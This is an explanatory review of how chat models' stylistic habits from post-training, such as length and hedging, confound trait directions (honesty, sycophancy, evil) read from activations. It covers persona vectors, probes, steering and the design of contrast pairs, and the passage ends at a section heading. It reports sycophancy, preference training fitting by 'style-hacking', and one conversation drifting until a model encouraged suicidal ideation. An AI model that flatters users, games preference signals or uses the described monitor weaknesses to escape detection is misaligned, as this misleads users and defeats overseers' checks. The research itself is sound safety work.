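# How post-training style habits confound the reading of traits from chat models' activations

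## How a trait is read from a chat model's activations

Large language models are neural networks that write text one piece at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Safety researchers want to know whether a model's answer is honest, whether it is sycophantic (tells users what they want to hear), and whether the model behaves differently because a conversation looks like a test. The finished text may not show these traits, so some researchers look for them in the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. This method takes little compute and often seems to work. But chat models also have strong habits of style, such as writing at length, hedging, agreeing and breaking their answers into lists. These habits affect the same numbers, so a score meant to measure honesty may partly measure length.

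### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model can process a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each an identifying number. For example, "cat" might become token 1777 (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The model replaces that number with a vector, a list of often more than a thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

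Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. This produces a running sum that researchers call the residual stream. In most of the work described here, an activation is the value of that sum at one layer for one token, so a 200-token answer from a model with 32 layers has 6,400 activations.

A chat model is trained in two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and can imitate many kinds of writer. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a family of processes, including training on curated conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, that teach the model to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A chat model also takes a system prompt, a standing instruction that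 comes before the user's message.

The search for traits relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores many features as directions in the space of activations, so that an activation further along a direction means more of that feature. In the classic illustration, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun separates a weak version of the hypothesis (some features are roughly linear) from a strong one (nearly all are), and judges the strong version almost certainly false for today's language models. The weak version is enough to start the search, but it doesn't specify which features are linear, and it gives no more reason to expect a direction for honesty than one for word count.

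### The usual recipe

Much current work follows a procedure set out in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) reimplements it for seven traits and shows the steps clearly.

Researchers begin with two opposed system prompts. For sycophancy, the positive prompt tells the model to agree with users' opinions even when that makes its answers less accurate, and the negative prompt tells it to be candid. Each prompt has five wordings, and the model answers the same 20 questions under each wording, giving 100 responses per side. These numbers vary between studies. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses eight instructions and 15 questions, and has about 200 usable responses per condition.

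The model sometimes ignores the instruction, refuses it or produces nonsense, so a second language model acts as a judge and scores each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Wu and Henriksson keep a response only if it scores at least 50 on both. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) keeps positive responses that score 50 or more for the trait and negative ones that score 50 or less, and drops refusals. Its first vectors for sycophancy and toxicity validated poorly, partly because the judge misclassified these subtler traits, and a stronger judge with more samples fixed the problem. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) discards responses that score from 30 to 70. In the same paper, four human annotators read 100 responses without seeing the judge's scores and found that 79% clearly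 expressed one side of the trait.

If nothing passes the filter, the direction can't be computed. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the recipe to 53 traits in two openly available models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce positive examples whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil".

The judge scores only the trait and the coherence of the text, so the filter would not remove a difference in length, even if the sycophantic answers that pass were twice as long as the candid ones. The filter is also applied to each response separately, so the two sets of remaining responses may no longer cover exactly the same questions.

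The researcher next runs the surviving responses through the model and records the activations. Averaging over all the tokens of a response gives one vector per response at each layer. Wu and Henriksson also compute two alternatives, the average over the prompt's tokens and the activation at the prompt's last token, but use the response average in their experiments. They choose a layer about halfway up the network, where earlier work had found steering most effective. Write h⁺ for the mean vector of the trait responses at that layer and h⁻ for the mean vector of the opposite responses. The trait direction is the difference of means:

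v = h⁺ − h⁻

To score a new text, one averages its activations in the same way, calls the result h, and projects it onto v:

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖v‖ is the size of v. A higher score places the text further toward the trait. Lu and colleagues built vectors for 240 traits in a similar way. They also computed a related difference of means, between the default assistant and several hundred other characters, and tracked the projection onto it during conversations. In one exchange with a simulated user in distress, the projection moved away from the assistant end over many turns, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal ideation.

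Researchers often measure how good a score is by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random trait response scores above a random opposite one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to pick a threshold, as *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out. It does not show why one group ranks above the other.

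### Principal components, probes and steering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, get a direction from the same kind of data in another way. They give the model pairs of inputs that differ in the concept, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and flip the sign of every second difference. They then take the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most, and call it a reading vector. They flip the signs because principal component analysis subtracts the average, which would remove what the differences have in common if they all pointed the same way. The score is again a dot product, and 5 to 128 examples are usually enough. This method needs pairs, while the difference of means works on two unpaired sets, as the formulas in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) show.

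A probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations, usually by logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each entry of the activation a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum of the entries predicts the label as well as possible. The weights also form a direction, which *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) describes as the one that best separates the classes. A probe takes account of how widely the examples scatter around the two class averages, while a difference of means uses only the averages.

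Zou and colleagues treat prediction from activations as evidence of correlation only. To show that a direction causes a behaviour, one has to stimulate or suppress the direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Showing necessity requires removing the direction and measuring what is lost, and showing sufficiency requires putting it back after removal and checking whether the behaviour recovers. The correlations can still be useful. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, three LLaMA-2 chat models averaged 32% with standard scoring and 57% to 61% when Zou and colleagues picked the answer by its projection on a truthfulness direction.

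Most studies test causation by steering. They add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes and check whether the trait becomes stronger. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from early versions of a base model, OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from very early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model. This is some evidence that such directions are more than a by-product of post-training, though a base model's "evil" and "harmless" passages can also differ in length and tone.

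Steering shows that v affects the trait, but not whether v represents it. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) computed two vectors for each of five traits in two chat models, one by difference of means and the other by principal components. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, where 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at a right angle and −1 means they are opposite. The vectors therefore had little in common, but their effects on the text differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that successful steering cannot single out one direction as the model's representation of a concept. The effects may also have been similar because neither vector changed the text much at the strengths they used. In either case, steering is weak evidence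 of what a direction represents.

### How style enters the direction

Suppose that an activation is, near enough, a sum of separate contributions:

h = c + aT + bL + dH

T, L and H are directions for honesty, length and hedging. The numbers a, b and d give how much of each the text has, and c is everything else, such as the topic. Now take the mean over a set of honest responses and subtract the mean over a set of dishonest ones. If both sets answer the same questions, c roughly cancels, and

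v = (gap in a) T + (gap in b) L + (gap in d) H

where each gap is the difference between the two sets' averages. The difference of means is thus the sum of every feature's direction, weighted by how far the sets differ in that feature. The arithmetic treats all three features alike, whichever one the researcher had in mind.

As an invented example, suppose T (honesty), L (length) and H (hedging) are unit vectors at right angles, and the honest responses exceed the dishonest ones by 1 unit of honesty, 2 of length and 1 of hedging. Then v = T + 2L + H, which has size √(1 + 4 + 1) = √6. Its cosine is 1/√6 (about 0.41) with T and 2/√6 (about 0.82) with L. Because T, L and H are at right angles, the squared cosines add up to 1, so honesty accounts for one sixth of the "honesty direction" v and style for the other five sixths.

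Scores on v, with the short, flat lie set at zero, come out as follows.

| Response | Honesty | Length | Hedging | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, long, hedged | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Dishonest, short, flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, short, flat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Dishonest, long, hedged | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.04 |

If the two sets contain only long, hedged, honest answers and short, flat lies, the direction separates them perfectly and the AUROC is 1. If the test set instead contains short honest answers and long, hedged lies, every lie scores higher than every honest answer, so the AUROC is 0. If the honesty gap is set to zero, the direction becomes 2L + H, which has no honesty component but still separates long, hedged answers from short, flat ones without error.

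Changing the method changes the mixture but doesn't remove the problem. If every pair differs by exactly these gaps, the first principal component is the same v. If the length gap also varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 2, the component turns further toward length and its cosine with honesty falls to 0.26. A logistic probe can align with honesty better or worse than v does. If each feature varies independently and normally within the sets, by the same amount in both, then a probe trained on plenty of data weights each feature by its gap divided by its variance. With standard deviations of 0.5 for honesty and hedging and 1 for length, the cosine with honesty rises to 0.67. With 1 for honesty and hedging and 0.5 for length, it drops to 0.12. The probe gives more weight to features that differ more reliably between the sets, and length may well differ more reliably than honesty.

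The assumption that length and hedging have directions of their own is fairly well supported for length. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response. Even at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's error on natural-language datasets was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B lengthened its answers to school mathematics problems, and subtracting it shortened them. There may be no single length direction that works across datasets, since probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the constant guess on another in only 29 of 44 cases. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that early-layer signals correlated strongly with the position reached in the output,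 and that scaling a few units could change output length without making the text less informative.

Averaging activations over tokens gives long and short responses equal weight, but it does not remove the effect of length. In a response of T tokens, the number of tokens still to come runs from T − 1 down to 0 and averages (T − 1)/2. If activations track that number, and one set's responses are on average 100 tokens longer than the other's, the averaged activations still reflect a difference of 50 tokens. Length also affects the average if activations track position, because a long response includes late positions that a short one never reaches.

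Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, applied this recipe to hedging. They ranked questions by how much doubt three chat models expressed in their answers, then took the difference in mean activations between the most and the least hedged. They read the activations at the last token of the question. On three sets of trivia questions, adding this direction made the models hedge more and subtracting it made them hedge less. Together with the result on prompt-end length, this suggests that reading activations from the prompt instead of the response does not avoid the style confound, because the prompt activations already partly reflect the style of the coming answer.

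The assumption of right angles is less secure. Braun notes that feature directions often overlap, so a change along one shifts the other, and some overlaps are inherent to the features, as with toxicity and negative sentiment. Hedging and honesty probably overlap in this way. Ji and colleagues found that the doubt a model expresses correlates moderately with its actual uncertainty, measured by how much the meaning of its answers varies across repeated samples, so an honest answer sometimes requires a hedge. A trait such as impoliteness is mostly a matter of style. Because of these overlaps, a clean split into sixths is possible only in the invented example.

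Published figures don't settle how much of a trait direction is style. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimensions of variation among their characters explain between 19% and 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary assistant responses, and they attribute the rest to content and syntax. The rest could include a lot of style, but these figures describe all the variation in ordinary chat, whereas a trait direction depends on the differences between two particular sets of responses. Those differences change with the prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used different prompt formats on the same samples and got vectors whose cosine similarities with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Subtracting a length direction from v would help only to the extent that one can find the right length direction.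 It therefore remains unclear how much of any real trait direction is style and how anyone could tell, since a direction made entirely of style can separate the same two sets of responses just as well.

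## What post-training does to a model's style

Chat models from different companies write much the same way. They acknowledge the question, break the answer into lists, add caveats and often end with a summary. Base models don't reliably do any of this, and may respond to a question by repeating it or making up more questions. A trait direction can pick up style only if style varies in the activations, so it helps to know how large these habits are and where in the model they appear.

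### Where the habits come from

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference optimization comes next. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Both steps affect the style of the model's answers as well as their content. The example answers often come from a few writers who follow one house style, or from an existing chat model such as GPT-4, and the new model picks up their habits. Preference optimization can then strengthen these habits, since the models that score answers during training tend to give higher scores to long, structured ones.

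In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 examples, whose form they chose deliberately. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers discarded Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. They wrote other answers themselves in one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Human judges rated the model at least as good as GPT-4 on 43% of test prompts, and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%.

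"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The evidence is indirect. It shows that 1,000 well-chosen examples can produce an assistant people like, but people who compare answers may be responding to their form.

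### Comparing a base model with its chat version

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the matching base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly openers and connectives such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words such as "cannot" and "sorry" that begin a disclaimer or a refusal. The words that stated facts mostly matched. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, and in all three pairs the differences were largest at the start of an answer.

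These percentages probably understate the difference, because the base model predicts each token from the chat model's own preceding words. After "Thank you for asking!", it can easily continue in the same manner, though it might never have written that opening on its own. A token that looks stylistic can also determine the content, since an answer that begins with "I cannot" will usually contain different information from one that begins with "Sure". Style and substance are therefore hardest to separate at the positions where the two models differ most.

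Later comparisons also show that much of the change comes early in the response. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the predictions of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version differed more than three times as much over the first nine tokens as over the whole response. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that alignment training concentrates probability sharply at the start of the output, which makes repeated answers more alike.

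Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, had base and chat models predict existing web pages, code, books and papers. Llama-2-7B's chat version did worse overall. Its perplexity per word (roughly, the number of equally likely words it has to choose among) was 13.9, against 9.9 for the base model. But the chat version predicted better in 17 of the 26 kinds of context where the two clearly differed, including conversational phrases. Post-training seems to have narrowed the range of text that the model predicts well.

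Post-training also changes more than the length of a model's responses. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and chat models continue the same human-written openings, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

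Anand and colleagues then adapted the usual method for finding trait directions, comparing two models instead of two system prompts. They subtracted the base model's mean activation from the chat model's, using 25 openings, and removed the resulting direction while the chat model wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 chat models, and removing random directions did not have this effect. They used Pangram to choose the layer, which favours a large drop on that detector, but three other detectors also flagged less text in nearly every model. One difference of means therefore captures much of the recognizable style in many chat models. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-RLVR, Pangram's detection rate fell by less than 6 points, so the style of some models may not lie along a single direction, or at least not along this one.

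### How far the hypothesis holds

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, where the program may use the pretrained model. After pretraining, strong scores in mathematics, translation and instruction following were already possible, but often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this reading, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to access, a larger effect than a change of format.

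Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model uses it in an answer. In six base models and their post-trained versions, probes distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made those answers worse on average, lowering their d′ (the distance between the two classes in standard deviations) by 0.34. Probes for the truth of negated statements scored near the maximum in every model. Several base models still answered badly on this task, and post-training fixed their answers.

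Both results fit the idea that post-training leaves the representation of an input text largely intact, but not the idea that it only adds polish, because it made one judgment worse and another much better. In the two models for which Laubrock could compare successive training stages, the change in authorship judgments came from altered weights in the early layers. From the middle layers onward, the change showed up at the tokens after the text, where the model prepares its answer, rather than at the text's own tokens.

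### Preference training and style features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked at how preference training uses style inside the model. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder turns the activation x into thousands of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that are not:

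x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and f is how active that feature is at the current token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many active features. This tends to produce features that respond to one recognizable thing, such as flattery or code syntax. A language model can write a short description of each feature.

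Ferrao and colleagues took two models that were already chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it (with about 2 and 9 billion parameters), and froze their weights. At layer 12 they trained an adapter, a single added layer that reads each activation and strengthens, weakens or ignores each feature. The training data contained a preferred and a rejected answer to every prompt. The adapter had to minimize

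loss = −log σ(10 (p⁺ − p⁻) − 5)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model that found the two answers equally likely would have a loss of 5.01. Because p⁺ and p⁻ are averages per token, the formula does not itself favour longer answers.

A second language model sorted the feature descriptions into categories. The style category covered punctuation, lists, headings, capital letters, length and tone, and the alignment category covered ethics, honesty, flattery, harm and refusal. With the adapter, the share of active features related to style rose by 155% in the 2B model, from 19% to about half, and by 256% in the 9B model, from 12% to about 42%. The share related to alignment fell by 44% in the 2B model and 54% in the 9B model.

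A feature can be active without affecting the result, so Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and remeasured the loss.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
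| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style changes undoes 58% of the adapter's improvement and leaves the loss slightly worse than it would be if the model had no preference between the two answers. Switching off the alignment changes undoes about 1%. The pattern is weaker in the 9B model, where the figures are 21% for style and 6% for alignment, and more than half of the improvement remains when both groups are off. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter fits the preference data by adjusting presentation, which they call "style-hacking".

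The automatic labels are a possible weak point. One author labelled 300 descriptions per category by hand, and these labels correlated with the automatic ones at 0.45 to 0.76. Only slightly more than half of the features automatically labelled as alignment in that sample belonged in that category. Ferrao and colleagues therefore calculated a worst case in which every mislabelled feature has no effect. The effect per style feature in the 2B model then drops from 37 times that of an alignment feature to 22 times, and in the 9B model it is still about 3 times as large, so labelling errors of this kind would not reverse the result.

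The category definitions are a bigger problem. Evasiveness and statements of limitations count as alignment, which covers much of what one would call hedging, while code syntax counts as style. In the 2B model, the style features also account for about half of all feature activity on standard tests before the adapter has any effect, so they probably do more than control form.

The adapter is also a poor stand-in for ordinary post-training. It acts at one layer and damages the text so badly that the 2B model ran words together without spaces. With the adapter, the 9B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76% to 0%, whereas training the whole model on the same kind of loss gave 78%. In the 2B model, full training failed too, and the score fell from 53% to 4%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushes style features to extremes because nothing in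 the loss keeps it close to the original model. If so, ordinary preference training may rely on style much less than these percentages suggest.

With new adapters that could not change the style features, the 9B model still reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before, while the 2B model only reached 3.90. Changing style was therefore a convenient but largely unnecessary way to fit the preferences in the larger model.

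A smaller experiment in the same paper may matter more for trait directions. Ferrao and colleagues steered the 2B model with the difference of means between preferred and rejected answers. The loss fell only from 6.99 to 5.64, and linear probes distinguished preferred from rejected answers with at most 55% accuracy. The adapter did far better because it could adjust different features in different contexts. Its reliance on style therefore doesn't imply that the preference data contain one strong style direction that any other difference of means would pick up.

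Minder and colleagues examined what real post-training did to the same 2B model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base and chat models together, which gives each feature one vector in each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in the base model, post-training may have added that feature. One such feature tracked the length of response the user asked for, which is a matter of style. Others responded to false statements by the user, to questions about the model's own feelings and to several different reasons for refusing. Post-training therefore changed features close to the traits researchers look for, as well as features of style. The study covers only one middle layer, and the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

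About 40% of these chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The last token of a chat prompt is normally one of these markers, and researchers often read traits there. Laubrock likewise found the effects of post-training at positions after the text. Reading activations at the last prompt token, before the response begins, therefore doesn't avoid these effects.

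### Traits that exist before post-training

A trait direction that existed before post-training can't consist entirely of style habits from post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished OLMo-3 chat model. They could first extract such vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, but the directions may form earlier, because the method works only on a model that can already write coherent text.

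Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text. For the trait "evil", they also tried stories and dialogues. A vector taken from stories raised the evil score of dialogues by about 25 points out of 100, compared with 19 for a vector taken from dialogues. This is decent evidence that the vector isn't tied to one format, though all the formats could share a difference in tone.

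Post-training then changed how strongly the vectors steered the model. Instruction tuning weakened steering only for impoliteness, which fits the polite tone of its example answers. Preference tuning weakened steering toward evil and sycophancy. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, made little further difference. Much of this held in a second model, Apertus-8B, although most of its earlier vectors for evil barely steered the chat version.

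So a sycophancy direction probably doesn't consist only of habits that post-training installed. It may still contain style, which base models represent too. The early vectors also had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the ones from the end of pretraining, so both could contain other material. And most researchers compute their vectors from a chat model's own responses, with whatever stylistic habits those responses have.

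### The assistant axis

Many trait directions may also share a component distinct from both the trait and any single habit of style. Lu and colleagues had three chat models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and computed a mean activation vector for each. The first principal component of these vectors had fantastical characters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other, with the models' default assistant close to the consultants' end. When they repeated the analysis with their trait vectors, the first component had traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. Their "assistant axis" is the difference between the default assistant's mean activation vector and the mean for the other characters.

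If a researcher contrasts "evil" responses with "harmless" ones, the harmless responses probably resemble the default assistant more, so the difference of means includes a component along the assistant axis. The same could happen with rude and polite responses, or reckless and careful ones. If two trait directions each have a cosine of 0.6 with the axis and their remaining components are orthogonal, their cosine with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal, so a cosine of 0.36 would look like a real link between the two traits.

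Steering along the axis changes both a model's style and its conduct. When Lu and colleagues steered strongly away from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Subtracting the whole axis from a trait direction to remove style could therefore also remove part of the trait.

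This axis probably existed in some form before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's responses through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and got nearly identical principal components. Because both models processed the same texts, this result shows that the base model also distinguishes these responses, perhaps partly by their style. Steering base models along the axis is better evidence because the models then generate their own text. The steered models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of religious callings.

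Chat models thus have many style habits that a contrast can pick up, and some of these lie along directions that are easy to find. But this doesn't show how much style a given trait direction contains.

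## Writing contrast pairs that differ in the trait and not the style

The most direct way to keep style out of a difference of means is to match the style of the examples on both sides. Researchers build contrast pairs in four main ways, each of which holds different things fixed.

| Design | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers under opposed system prompts | The questions | Length, tone, layout, hedging, refusals |
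| Multiple-choice answers | The question and both options | The answer letter, or "yes" and "no" |
| Matched rewrites | Topic, length and whatever else the writer checks | Anything the writer doesn't check |
| One fixed response behind two descriptions of the speaker | Every token of the response | The description, and what the model expects of that speaker |

### Free answers under opposed prompts

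Researchers usually give the model two opposed system prompts and use whatever it writes as the contrast pairs. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints such prompts for an "evil" vector. One set begins "You are a Evil assistant." and asks for malice, while the other begins "You are a helpful assistant." and asks for ethical answers that promote human wellbeing. The second set describes the default assistant, and the prompts for sycophancy and hallucination open the same way, so all three vectors may share a component along the assistant axis.

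Giving a model a role can also change how much it writes. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues took requests from real chat logs in which the user had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and had eight models answer with and without the role. The answers with a role were systematically longer. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for expert depth. In the Qwen models, where length grew most, the role raised this score by an average of 0.965 across all pairs, but by only 0.459 in pairs whose lengths were within about 20% of each other. In those pairs, the gain in procedural completeness also fell, from 0.687 to 0.225, and a small drop in the score for avoiding unsupported facts disappeared.

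These scores measure texts rather than activations, and they compare answers written with a role to answers written without one. Still, if half of an apparent gain in expertise disappears once the answers are matched for length, a direction computed from the unmatched answers could easily reflect length to a large extent.

Ji, Lee and colleagues don't consider the unmatched figure simply wrong, though, because they treat length as a mediator, a step through which the role has its effect. The role makes the model elaborate, which adds both depth and room for invented facts. Matching on length therefore removes part of the real effect. The same is true for many traits. A candid answer may need an extra sentence to explain why the user is mistaken, and a direction from length-matched pairs would cover only the candour that needs no extra words.

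Trimming can't make some pairs comparable. One model in the study refused to write a medical case study when it had no role, but wrote a detailed one with invented references when given the role of "Medical Researcher". A researcher who wants matched pairs has to drop this pair or write a new answer.

### Multiple-choice answers

A multiple-choice pair avoids differences in length and layout almost entirely. The prompt contains a question and two options, and the researcher appends the letter of one option or the other, so the two sides differ in a single token. The researcher then reads the activations at that letter's position.

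That token adds a confound, because if the trait answer were always (A), the difference of means would partly be the difference between the letters A and B. The standard remedy is to shuffle the options. If t is the trait's contribution to a difference and u is the contribution of having an A instead of a B, pairs with the trait answer at (A) give t + u, pairs with it at (B) give t − u, and the average over equal numbers of each is t.

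In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that this remedy is incomplete. They built vectors in this way for 40 datasets, mostly about personality and AI risk, in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its size, and measured how much the model favoured the trait answer over the other one. They defined steerability as the slope of this preference against the vector's strength, so a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

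Steerability varied widely from question to question, and in several datasets almost half the questions had a negative slope. In some datasets, much of the variation depended on which token stood for the trait answer, even though the options were balanced. The vector worked better when the trait answer was (B) in a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and when it was (A) in one about self-awareness. Across datasets, vectors tended to work better toward "Yes" than toward "No". These biases affect how far the vector moves the model, unlike an ordinary preference for one letter, which affects where the model starts.

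Balancing cancels the letter's contribution only if that contribution is equally large in both arrangements. If A-pairs give t + u and B-pairs give t − 0.5u, where t is the trait and u is the letter, the average still contains 0.25u. Later layers could also respond differently to the same change in activations depending on the letter. The results don't show which of these happened, and in many datasets most of the variation had no known cause.

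The failures seem to depend more on the data than on the model. Datasets that steered well in one model usually did so in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors under new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked under the original prompt mostly still worked, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They worked somewhat less well when the new prompt changed the model's behaviour more.

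Braun and colleagues then varied the form of the pair, using 36 datasets from the same collection and the same Llama model. A prompt could include the answer token, an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these, which makes seven types. The vectors from types that included the answer token had cosines of 0.25 to 0.86 with one another, and those from types that left it out had cosines of 0.32 to 0.44. All the values below 0.25 came from comparing a type that included the token with one that didn't. Braun and colleagues point out that a model does different work when it is about to choose an answer than when it has just read one. Part of each vector therefore reflects where in the prompt the researcher read the activations.

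All seven prompt types steered about equally well on average, and for each type, 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way. Braun's thesis extends this work to individual questions, but it uses the same model and datasets, so it isn't an independent replication. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer whichever prompt type was used, with correlations between types often above 0.8. Which questions were easy to steer varied much more by type, and the results for the vector from worked examples alone were negatively correlated with those for many of the others. Vectors with similar average effects can therefore affect individual questions differently.

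The thesis also measures how many pairs are needed to get a stable vector. With only the answer token, most datasets needed about 100 pairs to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. With an instruction and no answer token, 10 pairs were usually enough for 0.95. This faster convergence could come from a cleaner signal for the trait or from a confound that all the pairs share. Such pairs repeat the same instructions before every question, so anything that distinguishes the instructions, including their wording and length, recurs in every difference. Varying the wording of the instructions would help to separate the two explanations.

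### Matched rewrites

Another option is to write both sides of each pair deliberately. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), matched for length, topic and syntactic structure. Single sentences have no headings or lists, which removes layout as a confound, but they don't look much like a chat model's answers.

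For longer texts, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite a response so that only the trait changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) examined how well this works for reward models, which are trained on preference judgments to score responses. Their rewriter was told to change only one attribute, such as sentiment, but it also fixed typos and altered tone, length and grammar. When they rewrote responses to the opposite sentiment and then back, the reward scores didn't return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

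Their solution is to compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out. Suppose the original has the trait T and some style s, and the rewriter leaves everything it touches in its own style q. The three versions are then

original = T + s

rewrite = q

rewrite of the rewrite = T + q

The original minus the rewrite is T + s − q, which mixes the trait with a change of style. The second rewrite minus the first is T. Reber and colleagues prove that the corresponding estimate for reward scores is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute.

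One could apply the same idea to contrast pairs by subtracting activations instead of scores. This would probably remove a rewriter's general habits, such as tidy grammar, but it is less suited to the style confounds that matter most here, because those tend to depend on the direction of the rewrite. If a rewriter inserts "I'm not certain, but" whenever it makes an answer honest and deletes it whenever it makes one dishonest, the first assumption fails and the hedge stays in the difference, so someone still has to count the hedges on both sides.

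### One response behind two speakers

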